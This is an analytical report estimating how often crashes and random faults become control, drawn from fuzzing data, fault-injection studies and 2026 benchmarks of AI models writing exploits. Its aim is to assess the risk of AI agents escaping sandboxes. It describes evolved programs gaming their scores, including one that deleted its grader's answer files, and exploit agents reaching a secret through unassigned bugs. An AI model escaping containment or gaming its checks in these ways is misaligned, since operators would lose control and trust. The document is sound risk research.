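Zou and colleagues' conference slides compare about 183 high-risk bugs, drawn from those that first looked minor, with about five real exploits, drawn from everything syzbot had reported. Because the two sets differ, dividing five by 183 to get 3 percent doesn't give a conversion rate. The abstract of *Love and Hate*, a related talk at the 2024 Off-by-One Conference, says that "only a tiny fraction" of the fuzzer's bugs became exploits on distributions. The abstract describes the same measurements as the SyzBridge paper, so it doesn't add independent support.

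In all ten cases (the five known exploits and the team's five), the fuzzer supplied at most a way to trigger the bug, and people wrote the exploit. Zou and colleagues note that exploits are much longer than trigger programs and need several further steps. The figures in the table therefore measure what skilled people can do with a fuzzer's findings, not how often a fuzzer's input gains control by itself, which is closer to what an accidental containment failure would require.

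### What the count of known exploits leaves out

The five exploits in the top row are those that somebody wrote and published. Writing a kernel exploit takes skill and time, and few people will put that effort into a bug that looks minor or that developers have already fixed. Attackers who write one have good reason to keep it private.

The SyzScope paper describes a case where this went wrong. Syzbot reported a kernel bug, and Linux developers fixed it upstream in 52 days. The fix then took more than a year to reach Android because nobody had recognised the bug as a serious security problem. Google began to see how severe it was only after attackers had been caught using it. The five bugs in the table come from kCTF's record for 2020 to 2022 and don't include this one, so five was already an undercount when Zou and colleagues published that figure.

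Official vulnerability records omit many of these bugs. Of the 53 bugs that SyzBridge singled out, 47 had no CVE entry. The SyzScope team had earlier requested entries for 32 of its high-risk bugs, and eight had received one by the time the paper appeared. Bugs in ordinary applications can also have worse effects than those first seen. The SyzBridge paper cites an earlier tool, Evocatio, which looked for worse effects in 38 known application bugs and found them in 19.

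The count of 53 may be too low. Each trigger program had ten minutes to work, and when some that failed got more time, one succeeded within an hour and another after 23 hours. For a sandbox, though, the count could also be too high, because an operator can block many of the kernel functions that an ordinary Ubuntu or Fedora user may call, and the agent can't reach a bug behind a blocked function. The share of high-risk kernel bugs that would let sandboxed code out could therefore be above or below 19 percent. Such bugs probably make up well over 0.1 percent of all syzbot bugs, unless the sandbox blocks most of the routes to them.

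### The bugs fuzzers find first

Fuzzing records are also a skewed sample of the bugs in a program. A fuzzer finds a bug quickly if many different inputs trigger it, and may never find one that needs a rare combination of conditions. In Hazimeh's example, a PNG image must begin with eight particular bytes, and a fuzzer that chose bytes at random would have a 1 in 2⁶⁴ chance of producing them. Modern fuzzers do much better because they keep any input that reaches new code and build on it. But they still have trouble finding bugs that depend on something other than which lines of code have run.

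Ding and Le Goues found that OSS-Fuzz detected bugs a median of five days after developers introduced them. For the bugs that developers fixed, the median fix took about another five days. These figures leave out every bug that OSS-Fuzz had not found. Easy bugs can also hide harder ones. About 11 percent of the bugs that the service checked for this problem occurred so often that they kept the fuzzer from testing the code beyond them, and developers took longer to fix these than other bugs.

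A faulty memory write in OpenSSL, a library that encrypts much of the internet's traffic, had probably been in the code for two decades when Google found it (The Hacker News, 2024). The flaw could cause a crash or possibly let an attacker run code. Google found it with the help of AI-written fuzz targets, the small programs that pass a fuzzer's inputs to one part of the software, and said the existing human-written targets could not have exposed it. Google also pointed out that a test can run every line of a function and still miss a bug in it. GitHub's *Bugs that survive the heat of continuous fuzzing* warns that serious vulnerabilities remain in mature projects that have been in OSS-Fuzz for years.

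An agent that sends malformed data without much thought would probably run into the same shallow bugs as a fuzzer. Developers of well-maintained software will have fixed many of these, although a distribution can take months to adopt a kernel fix. An agent that reads the source code and reasons about it could find deeper bugs. Fuzzing records contain few of those, so the conversion rates above may not apply to them.

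## Random faults and blind search

Fault-injection experiments come closer to a pure accident than the kernel exploits in those records, which were written by people who wanted control. Engineers take a working program, flip a bit or corrupt an instruction at random, and record what happens. Most of them want to know how cosmic rays or failing parts affect computers, so they sort the outcomes by reliability, as no effect, a crash, or an undetected wrong result. Few studies have a category for security breaches.

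### Where the fault lands

Vinciguerra, Russo and colleagues (2026), in *CHAOS*, flipped single bits in a simulated processor while it ran eight small programs, including a sorting routine and an image compressor. The outcome depended largely on where the flip landed. A flip in the fast memory that holds upcoming instructions usually crashed the program. Flips in main memory rarely did, because most of that memory held nothing critical to the program's next steps. When a main-memory flip didn't cause a crash, the program finished with either the right answer or a wrong one, with no warning of the error.

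Some of the programs that kept running behaved very differently from normal. The team compared readings from 20 hardware counters, which record events such as completed instructions, with those from a fault-free run. When faults in the data cache made the sorting program give wrong results without crashing, the readings differed from the fault-free run by more than 20,000 percent on average. In Dullien's terms, such a program may well be in a weird state, but nobody is supplying inputs to steer it.

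Similar experiments exist for boundary components. *Resilient Virtualized Systems Using ReHype* (2021) describes random faults in Xen, a widely used virtual machine monitor, in campaigns of 300 to more than 2,800 faults each. According to the paper, one kind of corruption can make the monitor execute whatever is at an arbitrary location in memory, with the monitor's full privileges. This does not amount to control, because nobody chose the location, and the paper reports the result as a crash.

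The Xen study sorts faults into crashes or hangs, silent failures (in which programs inside a virtual machine go wrong) and faults with no visible effect. A fault that only let one virtual machine read another's data would count as having no visible effect. *Certify the Uncertified* (2022) addresses isolation more directly. It proposes flipping random bits in processor registers to test whether Jailhouse, a virtual machine monitor under study for use in cars, keeps its partitions separate.

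### Faults in login code

Xu, Chen and colleagues (2001), in *An experimental study of security vulnerabilities caused by errors*, counted security failures. They injected single-bit errors into the login checks of two network servers, an FTP server for transferring files and an SSH server for remote logins. The errors affected the instructions that decide which code runs next. The percentages below cover only activated errors, meaning those the server encountered while running.

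| Outcome | Share of activated errors |
|---|---|
| Security compromised, with a lasting opening | 1–2% |
| Crash | 43–62% |
| Wrong behaviour without a crash | 7–12% |

The remaining quarter to half presumably had no visible effect. For each error that left a lasting opening, about 20 to 60 caused a crash. But about 8.5 percent of the crashes also involved a temporary opening, or another 4 to 5 percent of activated errors. A log that recorded only "crash" would have omitted more security failures than the 1 to 2 percent in the top row.

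These failures did not require anyone to steer a weird machine. On Intel's x86 processors, the instructions for "jump if equal" and "jump if not equal" differ by a single bit, so one flip can reverse a decision to refuse a login. The server then lets the wrong person in while still running its own code. The 1 to 2 percent is therefore a rate of failed access checks, not of control over the program.

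Xu and colleagues also aimed the errors at the login sections, which are especially sensitive and made up only 2 to 8 percent of each server's code. If errors elsewhere were harmless, an error at a random place in the code would compromise security at most 0.02 to 0.16 percent of the time. *Using Memory Errors to Attack a Virtual Machine* (Govindavajhala and Appel, 2003) cites a similar figure from earlier research, about 0.1 percent for an error in SSH's code.

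Experiments on firewalls, which decide what network traffic may pass, gave a similar result. Chen, Xu and colleagues (2004), in *Modeling and evaluating the security threats of transient errors in firewall software*, found that about 2 percent of errors injected into the code of two Linux firewalls caused a security vulnerability. Some vulnerabilities disappeared with the error, while others lasted until someone restarted the machine. The team then simulated a network with 20 firewalls and an assumed 0.1 errors per day. Over a year, two machines on average had a security violation.

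Many sandboxes limit an agent's network access with rules similar to a firewall's. But an agent can't normally flip a random bit in a firewall by sending it a malformed request. A memory-safety bug corrupts particular data in a particular way, which may be far more or far less useful than a random flip. The 2 percent figure is therefore a guide to how fragile security checks are once something has damaged them, but not to how often an agent's mistakes would damage them.

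### When a program is waiting for the error

Govindavajhala and Appel obtained much higher rates with equally random errors. They tested the Java virtual machine, which is a language runtime, not a simulated computer. It checks untrusted Java programs before running them to keep them from interfering with trusted code. The researchers wrote a program that passed these checks but could use almost any error in its own memory to take control of the runtime. While it ran, they flipped one bit chosen at random from the computer's physical memory.

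| Runtime | Trials | Program gained control | Runtime or operating system crashed |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | 3,032 | 998 (33%) | up to 400 (13%) |
| Sun | 292 | 112 (38%) | 46 (16%) |

Many flips missed the program's data. In the IBM trials, the program detected a changed bit 1,353 times and gained control in 74 percent of those cases. In a separate test that confined flips to the program's own address space, about 70 percent were usable.

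Govindavajhala and Appel also asked whether control or a crash would come first if errors kept arriving. If each error has a probability *p* of giving control and *q* of causing a crash, the probability that control comes first is

*p* / (*p* + *q*).

For the IBM runtime this is about 71 percent. The same formula gives only about 2 to 4 percent for the lasting openings found by Xu and colleagues. The two experiments damaged different things in different software, so preparation may not explain the whole gap. But preparation does explain why random memory errors so often helped this program when they would be useless to most others.

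The 33 percent rate therefore doesn't apply to an agent's accidents, because the researchers had decided beforehand how their program would use a random bit flip. An agent that wrote such a program and waited for an error would be trying to gain control, even if the error itself was random. An ordinary build script or data-processing job isn't written to use a flipped bit, which would most likely crash it, spoil its output or do nothing.

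### What feedback adds to random changes

Random changes can also become more productive if something keeps the promising ones. *Empirical Security Analysis of Software-based Fault Isolation through Controlled Fault Injection* (Bars, Schloegel and Bernhard, 2025) tested the walled-off memory region in Chrome's V8 engine. V8 should keep its trusted memory intact even if an attacker controls everything inside that region. The paper's tool altered data as V8 read it from the region, then checked for corruption outside it.

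The tool found 19 security bugs, of which Google's developers fixed 17 and marked two as duplicates. These bug counts don't show what share of the injected faults led to a breach. The design also assumes an attacker who already controls the region, which is far more control than an agent would get from an ordinary crash.

Like other modern fuzzers, the tool normally built on any alteration that reached new code. The researchers ran it with and without this feedback, ten times each for three days. The result without feedback is the most relevant to blind search. They also ran a version of Google's own JavaScript fuzzer that they had adapted to corrupt the region.

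| Method | Security bugs found in ten three-day runs |
|---|---|
| Random alterations with feedback | 6 |
| Random alterations without feedback | 0 |
| Adapted Google fuzzer | 1 |

Each run used 384 parallel processes, so each row represents about 32 years of computing on a single processor thread. The version without feedback found only errors that Google doesn't treat as security problems. With ten runs, that result is still consistent with a true chance of success of up to about one in four per run. But the comparison suggests that feedback mattered a great deal, even though it rewarded only new behaviour and included no description of a breach.

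### Accidents that score well

Evolutionary algorithms also combine random changes with feedback. The computer creates many variants of a design or program, scores each one, and makes slightly altered copies of the best. The process involves no planning. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects 32 accounts of such experiments from the researchers who ran them. In several, the winning variants scored well because of a software fault.

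In one case, a program was rewarded for crashing its opponents. Students at the University of Texas entered programs in a 1997 tournament of five-in-a-row tic-tac-toe on an unlimited board. One entry, a neural network trained by evolution, could request squares extremely far from those already played. Opposing programs enlarged their boards to include the distant square, ran out of memory and crashed, which forfeited the match. Variants that made such moves won often, so selection kept them.

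A program playing the Atari game Q\*bert exploited two bugs. The first let it repeatedly kill an enemy by jumping off the platform with the enemy, without losing a life. The second was previously unknown. After a particular sequence of moves, the game failed to advance to the second level and kept awarding points. This raised the record score from around 24,000 to nearly a million. The game's original developers, who had worked on a different version, did not know about this second bug.

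In the video game NERO, players placed walls so that evolving robots would learn to walk around them. A flaw in the game's engine let the robots wiggle up the walls instead, and the behaviour spread until the developers fixed the flaw. In an aircraft-braking simulation, evolution favoured designs with forces so large that their numerical values overflowed and sometimes came out as zero, which the program scored as a perfectly gentle landing.

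Another experiment came closer to a containment failure. GenProg, a system that evolves repairs for faulty programs, scored each variant by comparing its output with correct answers stored in files. One variant deleted the files. The scoring program then had no answers to compare against, so it gave perfect scores to that variant and to the others. This required no memory-safety bug, because nothing prevented the variants from deleting the files.

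Selection can make such events common very quickly. Suppose, in an invented example, that each new variant has a 1 in 10,000 chance of stumbling on a fault, and that each generation has 1,000 variants. The first success should take about ten generations. If variants that use the fault leave twice as many copies as the others, and the copies inherit the behaviour, their odds double each generation:

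odds after *t* generations = (1 / 999) × 2*ᵗ*.

After ten more generations, about half the variants have the fault. Finding it by chance is still just as unlikely, so someone who started counting then would be measuring how well the behaviour spreads once found.

Selection favors an accidental breach only if it improves the score. A variant that corrupted another program's memory without gaining points would probably disappear. Blind search also works poorly when success takes several steps and the early ones earn nothing, as with the eight bytes that must begin a PNG file. The feedback in the V8 experiment helped because it rewarded progress through the code before any breach occurred.

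Reinforcement learning, which developers use to train both game-playing programs and language models, likewise makes rewarded actions more likely. If an agent finished a training task by slipping through a gap in its sandbox, the training could strengthen whatever behaviour led it through the gap. The agent would not need to plan an escape, either the first time or later. Fixing the gap might not end the problem. When physicists patched a flaw that let an evolutionary algorithm place all its carbon atoms at one point, the algorithm exploited another flaw in their model on the next run.

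The cases show that selection can find and preserve faults that skilled people have missed, but not how often this happens. Lehman and colleagues chose the best stories from 90 submissions, and nobody counted the many experiments in which no such fault appeared.

### Agents that can read the result

Unlike a random bit flip or an evolving population, a language-model agent can understand what has just happened. In the login experiment, an error could open the server, but somebody still had to use the opening. An agent that keeps retrying a refused login might get in that way without intending to break anything. It could then read the files it found, recognise a password in one of them, and use that password in its next command. A population of blind variants would need a separate lucky change for each of these steps, or a reward along the way.

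The probability of a containment failure that starts with a random fault is therefore roughly

P(the fault creates an opening) × P(the agent uses it, given the opening).

Fault-injection studies estimate only the first factor, and the closest ones used servers and firewalls that are more than twenty years old. The second factor could be close to zero for a simple script and much higher for a capable agent looking for a way to finish its task. It could also be lower for an agent that recognises an opening, because that agent can stop and report it.

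If the fault causes only a crash, the agent would have to develop an exploit on purpose. Its chance of success would then depend on skills that play no role in bit flips and that evolving game players don't have.

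## Tests in which AI models try to turn crashes into control

Several teams measured those skills in 2026. They gave AI models real bugs, or programs likely to contain some, and told the models to write exploits that gain control. The results therefore measure how often a model succeeds when it tries, but not how often an agent doing other work would try.

Four of these tests have results for several models, and they differ in how much help the model gets. In one, the model gets only a program to search. In the others, it gets a collection of crashes, the fix for a known bug, or an input that triggers a known bug. Most of the runs used models without the safeguards that normally block this kind of work, so the results measure what the models can do rather than what a typical customer could get from them.

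### Searching for a bug without a hint

Anthropic's OSS-Fuzz test takes its name and its targets from Google's fuzzing service. The model gets an entry point, a place where a fuzzer would feed inputs into a program. It must find a bug there and exploit it as far as it can. Anthropic grades the most severe result on a five-tier scale, from a basic crash at tier 1 to control at tier 5.

*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng et al., 2026) describes running each model once on each of roughly 7,000 entry points. Opus 4.6, an earlier Anthropic model, reached tier 1 in 150 to 175 cases, tier 2 about 100 times, and tier 3 once. Mythos Preview caused 595 crashes at tiers 1 and 2 and a handful at tiers 3 and 4, and it gained control of ten fully patched targets.

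Mythos Preview caused more than twice as many crashes as Opus 4.6 and gained control in ten cases, compared with none for Opus 4.6. Control was still rare, occurring in about 0.14 percent of its runs, or 1.6 percent of the runs that produced a crash.

Anthropic later changed the test. According to its *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5, the newer version has about 830 entry points from 228 projects. Each entry point has inputs known to cause a crash, but the model doesn't see them. The grading scale now has a separate level for a write primitive. The table combines these results with those in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1, which came out in September.

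| Model | Entry points where it caused a crash | Entry points where it gained control | Control as a share of crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | 61.5% | 0 | 0% |
| Mythos Preview | 76.7% | 12 | 1.9% |
| Mythos 5 | 80.0% | 13 | 2.0% |
| Opus 5 | 79.4% | 4 | 0.6% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 78.7% | 17 | 2.6% |

The change of targets greatly raised Mythos Preview's rates per entry point but barely affected its rate of control per crash. The model crashed about 9 percent of the entry points in the old version and 77 percent in the new one, and its rate of control per entry point rose tenfold, from 0.14 to 1.4 percent. The share of its crashes that ended in control rose only from 1.6 to 1.9 percent. For an operator who wants to know what a crash is likely to lead to, this rate per crash is more useful than the rate per entry point.

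Mythos 5 obtained a write primitive or better on 32.4 percent of the entry points (about 270), or two-fifths of those it crashed. But it gained control in only 13 of those 270 cases, about 5 percent. The test doesn't show how many of the other bugs were impossible to exploit and how many were just too hard for the model.

With counts this small, the difference between 13 and 17 could easily be chance. The difference between 4 and 17 probably isn't.

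### Choosing from a pile of Firefox crashes

Anthropic's other in-house test uses crashes that Opus 4.6 found in the JavaScript engine of Firefox 147 during work with Mozilla, which fixed the bugs in the next version. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview, the model receives all the crashes, sorted into 50 categories, and is told in each trial which category to start with. To succeed, it must read a secret and copy it to another directory, which JavaScript alone can't do. There are five trials per category, for a total of 250.

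Mythos Preview wrote a working exploit in 181 trials, or 72 percent, and gained partial control in another 29. Opus 4.6 had managed only two exploits in several hundred attempts, a rate of about 1 percent at most.

The 72 percent is the share of trials that succeeded, not the share of crashes that Mythos Preview could exploit. Almost every successful trial used the same two bugs, whichever crash category it had started from. Part of the task was to pick the most promising crashes, and the model did this very reliably. When Anthropic removed the crashes from those two bugs and ran the test again, Mythos Preview still did better than the older models. In all, it used four different bugs to gain control, while Opus 4.6 could use only one, and not reliably.

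If each of the 50 categories represented a separate bug, four exploited bugs would be 8 percent of the total. That figure is more relevant to accidental crashes, because an agent that happens to crash a service has only one crash to work with and can't choose the best of 50.

Another Anthropic model, Sonnet 4.6, did better after the two easiest bugs were removed. Based on a few transcripts, Anthropic suspects that Sonnet 4.6 had identified those bugs as the best candidates but could not exploit them. Without them, it worked more on bugs it could exploit.

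Later models have brought the success rate close to 100 percent. In a re-run that used the same supporting software for each model, Opus 4.8 succeeded in 8.8 percent of trials, Mythos Preview in 70.8 percent and Mythos 5 in 88.4 percent. Mythos 5.1 then reached 98 percent, failing in five of 250 trials. The crashes stayed the same throughout, so the whole rise from about 1 percent to 98 percent comes from the attacker.

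The test covers only Firefox's JavaScript engine. Anthropic runs the engine in a container without the browser's process sandbox or several other defences, so none of these successes amounts to taking over a computer through Firefox.

### Forty-one bugs in a defended engine

ExploitBench, the test by Lee and Brumley, leaves V8's normal defences on but gives the model a short description of the bug and the developers' fix, which points to the faulty code. As a result, every model could reach that code for at least 38 of the 41 bugs. Some models found it much harder to make the bugs cause a visible failure.

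| Model | Reached the faulty code | Caused a visible failure | Gained influence inside V8's walled-off memory | Gained influence beyond it | Ran its own code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 41 | 37 | 35 | 21 | 18 |
| GPT-5.5 | 41 | 27 | 13 | 2 | 0 |
| Opus 4.7 | 41 | 24 | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40 | 23 | 16 | 0 | 0 |
| Haiku 4.5 | 40 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

OpenAI makes GPT-5.5, Google makes Gemini 3.1 Pro, and Anthropic makes the other models. Mythos Preview gained control with 49 percent of the bugs it triggered. GPT-5.5 triggered nearly three-quarters as many bugs but gained control with none of them. It did succeed with one bug when it ran in OpenAI's own coding tool.

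The public models mostly got no further than the sandbox around V8's own memory. Lee and Brumley doubt that a lack of time explains this, because the failed runs ended after widely varying numbers of turns and did not cluster at the 300-turn limit. A turn is one round of thinking followed by one action.

Crashes are also an imperfect sign of danger in V8. Some V8 bugs make the engine generate wrong instructions for a web page's code but rarely cause a crash. Three of the 18 bugs that Mythos Preview exploited were in the part of the engine where such bugs occur.

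The table counts each bug by its best result in three runs. For the 18 bugs that Mythos Preview exploited, the median was two successes in three runs, so its success rate was probably around 30 percent per run, compared with 44 percent per bug. Anthropic now also publishes a rate per run, which for Mythos 5.1 was 54 percent (it gained control in 222 of 410 runs). In half of those runs, the test software prompted the model to continue whenever it stopped early.

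Prompts like these can change the results in either direction. Lee and Brumley's version raised the number of bugs on which GPT-5.5 gained influence inside V8's walled-off memory from 13 to 22. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the number fell from 16 to 8, partly because the connection to the model failed more often.

On the bugs where Mythos Preview succeeded, it typically gained control between turn 110 and turn 200. An agent wouldn't do that much work by accident, and the work leaves a long record for a monitor to read. When Anthropic ran the same test with the safeguards of Fable 5, the public version of Mythos 5, they flagged 407 of 410 runs, after 27 turns on average. But the prompts openly asked for an exploit, and an agent that drifted into writing one during an ordinary job might be harder to recognise.

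### Nearly 900 bugs with a working trigger

The largest test, *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026), uses 898 bugs from ordinary programs, V8 and the Linux kernel. It comes closest to measuring a conversion rate per triggered bug, because the model starts with an input that already triggers the bug. The model also gets the source code and a description of the bug, but not the fix. It has one attempt of up to two hours, and the mitigations are off in the main version.

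To pass, the model must run unauthorised code and use it to fetch a secret. A second AI agent then reads the record of the attempt and decides whether the exploit used the assigned bug.

| Model | Ordinary programs (520 bugs) | V8 (185) | Linux kernel (193) | All (898) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 107 | 38 | 12 | 157 (17%) |
| GPT-5.5 | 71 | 27 | 22 | 120 (13%) |
| GPT-5.4 | 38 | 15 | 1 | 54 (6%) |
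| Opus 4.6 | 12 | 2 | 1 | 15 (2%) |

Three other models solved 12 tasks or fewer. One of them, Opus 4.7, solved seven, fewer than the older Opus 4.6. Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro often stopped early after judging that the bug was not exploitable. Some of those judgements may have been right. Nobody knows how many of the 898 bugs can be exploited at all, so the percentages reflect both the models' skill and how exploitable the bugs are.

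Together, the models, including two that had extra runs of up to six hours, exploited 239 of the bugs, so at least 27 percent were exploitable with the mitigations off. This is not an estimate for crashes in general, because Wang and colleagues chose memory-safety bugs for most of the set and, for the kernel, only bugs that were severe or that somebody had already exploited.

The stronger model, Mythos Preview, was still solving new tasks well after the second hour, while Opus 4.6 levelled off at about 15 successes within the first half hour. At the two-hour limit, Mythos Preview had run out of time on 24 percent of the tasks and GPT-5.5 on 36 percent. Mythos Preview alone exploited 56 of the targets, and GPT-5.5 alone exploited 26, so an operator who checks a component with one model can't assume that another would fail on the same bugs.

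The models did better with V8 bugs that people had reported than with those a fuzzer had found. Wang and colleagues think this is because people tend to report bugs with a clear security impact, while many fuzzer crashes are shallow. This fits the evidence from fuzzing records and suggests that an exploitation rate from hand-picked bugs will be too high for the crashes an agent would cause by accident.

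When OpenAI's ordinary safety filters were on, they blocked GPT-5.5 before its first action in 88 percent of the tasks under the standard prompt. In the rest, the model made no progress towards an exploit.

### What the mitigations prevented

Wang and colleagues then turned the standard mitigations back on and had each model repeat the tasks it had solved.

| Model | Solved with mitigations off | Solved again with them on | Share kept |
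|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 157 | 45 | 29% |
| GPT-5.5 | 120 | 21 | 18% |
| GPT-5.4 | 54 | 3 | 6% |
| The other four models together | 38 | 0 | 0% |

The mitigations stopped the weaker models entirely, but the strongest model still succeeded more than a quarter as often as it did without them. An operator who tested only the weaker models would have concluded that the mitigations were enough.

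The drop probably overstates the effect of the mitigations. A model that solves a task once may fail on a second try even if nothing has changed. On the ExploitBench bugs that Mythos Preview could exploit, for example, it typically failed in one run out of three. Some of the 112 successes that disappeared would probably have disappeared in a second run with the mitigations still off, but Wang and colleagues don't report one.

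The 45 remaining successes are 5 percent of all 898 bugs, and GPT-5.5's 21 are 2 percent. These are minimums, because models that failed a task the first time never tried it with mitigations on. They might have solved a few of these tasks with a second or longer attempt.

The share of V8 bugs that a model exploits can also depend heavily on the test, so a single conversion rate for V8 would be misleading. With the defences on, Mythos Preview exploited 44 percent of the V8 bugs in ExploitBench but only 9 percent of those in ExploitGym, a nearly fivefold difference. ExploitBench supplied the fix and allowed three runs per bug, while ExploitGym withheld the fix and allowed one. ExploitBench also drew its bugs from a public record of V8 exploits, while ExploitGym included many that only a fuzzer had found.

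### Getting in through a different bug

In ExploitGym, agents often gained control through a bug other than the one they were assigned. Mythos Preview fetched the secret in 226 tasks and used a different bug in 69 of them (31 percent). GPT-5.5 fetched it in 210 tasks and used a different bug in 90 (43 percent).

If all routes count, the two models succeed at almost the same rate, in 25 and 23 percent of the tasks. Mythos Preview's clear lead in the official scores comes largely from using the assigned bug more often.

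Wang and colleagues read the records and describe two ways in which agents switched to a flaw other than the assigned one. Usually the agent noticed a more powerful flaw nearby while studying the assigned one. More rarely, it decided the assigned flaw was useless and looked for others by reading the source code or, in a few cases, running its own fuzzer. The targets were old software versions, so the models may also have known of other flaws in them.

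These cases weaken the argument that a crash is harmless if the bug behind it can't lead to control. If an agent crashes a network service outside its sandbox, an expert's finding that the bug can't lead to control applies only to that bug. The agent has also learned from the crash that the service is fragile, and it may keep looking for a way through if it has a reason to. The agents in ExploitGym had such a reason, because their instructions were to fetch the secret.

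AI judges decided whether each exploit used the assigned bug or a different one. Wang and colleagues checked two of the judges against human experts on 58 attempts. One agreed with the experts every time. The other, which ran on Opus 4.6, made two mistakes, both times attributing an exploit to the assigned bug when it had used an unrelated one. Only a Claude-based judge assessed Mythos Preview's runs, so the true number of routes through unassigned bugs may be slightly above 69.

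Newer ExploitGym scores are not directly comparable with earlier ones. In its report on Mythos 5.1, Anthropic uses a reduced set of 869 bugs and lets the model under test judge its own exploits. Mythos 5.1 did better than Mythos 5 on that version.

### Finding bugs and converting them

The tests also show that a model can be very good at finding bugs but much worse at exploiting them. The clearest example is Opus 5, which caused crashes in the OSS-Fuzz test at nearly the same rate as Mythos 5 (79.4 versus 80.0 percent) but gained control only four times, compared with 13 times for Mythos 5.

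In the Firefox test, Opus 5 and Mythos 5 differed mainly in how often they went from partial control to a full exploit. Opus 5 reached at least partial control in 87 percent of its trials and Mythos 5 in 90 percent. Of those trials, 60 percent ended in a full exploit for Opus 5 and 98 percent for Mythos 5.

A test that counts only crashes can miss differences in how well models turn crashes into control. CyberGym asks models to reproduce known bugs in 1,507 tasks. Opus 4.8 caused at least one crash in 95.7 percent of them and Mythos 5 in 99.4 percent, which makes the two look almost equal, but in the Firefox test Mythos 5 wrote ten times as many exploits as Opus 4.8. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* makes a similar point about GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview. Both models scored close to the maximum on the tests used in early comparisons, and the gap between them became visible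 only on harder tests such as ExploitBench and ExploitGym.

SecurityWeek reports that Anthropic says Opus 5's weakness is deliberate, because the company avoided training it directly on offensive tasks. Avoiding such training may partly explain the weakness, but it isn't a dependable safeguard. Carlini and colleagues write that Anthropic did not explicitly train Mythos Preview to write exploits either, and that the ability came from general improvements in coding, reasoning and working independently. Opus 5 itself wrote exploits in 52 percent of the Firefox trials, compared with 9 percent for Opus 4.8.

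The size of the gap also depends on the test. In the Opus 5 system card, Anthropic describes the model as approaching Mythos 5 on ExploitGym with a two-hour limit. In ExploitGym, the model starts with a working trigger and has many different bugs to try, so its weakness in the Firefox test may not carry over to other software.

The gap also seems to matter little where no new exploit is needed. The UK government's AI Security Institute tests models on simulated company networks with common weaknesses such as outdated software, configuration errors and reused passwords. Opus 5 got all the way through one of these networks in eight of ten attempts and Mythos 5 in six of ten, which is effectively a tie with so few attempts. An operator with a badly configured sandbox therefore gains little from choosing a model that is poor at turning crashes into control.

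*Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that the November 2026 model is better at finding vulnerabilities than its predecessor but was less likely to leave its sandbox in controlled tests. A higher rate of turning crashes into control makes an escape attempt more dangerous, but a model that makes fewer attempts may still cause fewer containment failures.

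### Kernels, virtual machines and sandboxes

Most of the software in these tests is not the kind that would contain an agent. The kernel tasks in ExploitGym are an exception. The agent starts in a restricted sandbox inside a virtual machine and has to break through the kernel to reach the secret outside the sandbox. This resembles an escape from a container, although the virtual machine stays intact.

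Mythos Preview solved 12 of the 193 kernel tasks (6 percent) and GPT-5.5 solved 22 (11 percent). No other model solved more than one. With the mitigations on, Mythos Preview still solved three of its 12 and GPT-5.5 still solved eight of its 22, or about 2 and 4 percent of all the kernel tasks. Kernel exploits are hard partly because other programs constantly change the kernel's memory, and because a failed attempt leaves little information about what went wrong.

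These rates apply to an unusually dangerous set of bugs. Some came from kernelCTF, where researchers had already written exploits for them, and the rest were severe bugs from syzbot. The agents also had a working trigger for every bug, whereas in the SyzBridge experiments most of syzbot's triggers did nothing when an ordinary user ran them on a Linux distribution. The chance that one of these models could turn a random kernel crash into control in two hours should therefore be well below 6 to 11 percent.

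There is much less evidence on virtual machine monitors. Carlini and colleagues describe one bug that Mythos Preview found in a monitor in commercial use. It lets code inside a virtual machine write to parts of the host's memory that should be off limits. Crashing the host this way is easy, but the model could not produce a working exploit. Similarly, after a thousand runs on OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, the most critical bug the model had found let an attacker crash a machine over the network.

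But the same model got through some strong boundaries. It wrote exploits that gained higher privileges on Linux and other operating systems. In one case, it combined four vulnerabilities in a web browser and escaped both the browser's sandbox and the operating system's. These individual successes prove that a model can do this, but they don't measure how often it succeeds.

Outside testers also tested whether an early version of Mythos Preview could escape a sandbox. It was very good at escaping through known vulnerabilities and configuration errors. In a harder test with a properly configured sandbox and up-to-date software, it found no new exploits. Anthropic treats these results as a minimum estimate of the model's ability, because its performance was still rising when it reached the limit on how much text it could process. The results date from April 2026, and Mythos 5.1 has since outperformed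 Mythos Preview in both of Anthropic's in-house tests.

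## What exploit costs and real-world use add

How far anyone gets with a crash depends partly on how much they are willing to spend, so exploit costs offer a second kind of evidence about conversion rates. A fuzzer produces thousands of crashes for very little money. If most of them led easily to control, an exploit would cost hardly more than a crash, and anybody who wanted one could have it. When attempts cost about the same,

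cost per exploit = cost per attempt ÷ share of attempts that succeed.

If an attempt costs $20 and one in a hundred succeeds, each working exploit costs $2,000 on average. A high cost can therefore mean that each attempt takes a lot of work, that few attempts succeed, or both. Many published figures include only the cost of the attempts that worked, which makes exploits look cheaper than they are.

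### What exploits cost people

The best human baseline comes from *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017), a study by the RAND Corporation, a US research organisation. It covers 207 exploits from 2002 to 2016, taken from the files of a private research group. The group is anonymous, but some of its members had worked for governments, and governments used many of its products. All the exploits relied on zero-day vulnerabilities, which are flaws that had no public fix. Among the 127 exploits with the most complete records, about two-thirds used memory faults, and most of the others used errors in a program's logic.

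The files showed how long development took for 159 of the exploits, and the median was 22 days. Nearly a third took a week or less, 71 percent took a month or less, and the slowest took 955 days. These are calendar days, so they include breaks, sometimes months long, when the developer was doing something else.

The median of 22 days is measured from when the researchers had found a vulnerability and judged it worth exploiting, so it does not show that conversion is easy. Even then, 14 percent of the entries never got beyond a demonstration that an exploit was possible. The other 86 percent is a conversion rate only for bugs that experts had already picked. It excludes everything they looked at and rejected, as well as the crashes they never looked at.

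Ablon and Bogart also estimate the cost of labour. They assume a salary of $150,000, overheads of 40 percent and 261 working days a year. Finding a vulnerability takes about a month (21.45 working days), according to the developers they interviewed, and the median exploit takes another 15.73 working days:

(1.4 × $150,000 ÷ 261) × (21.45 + 15.73) ≈ $29,900.

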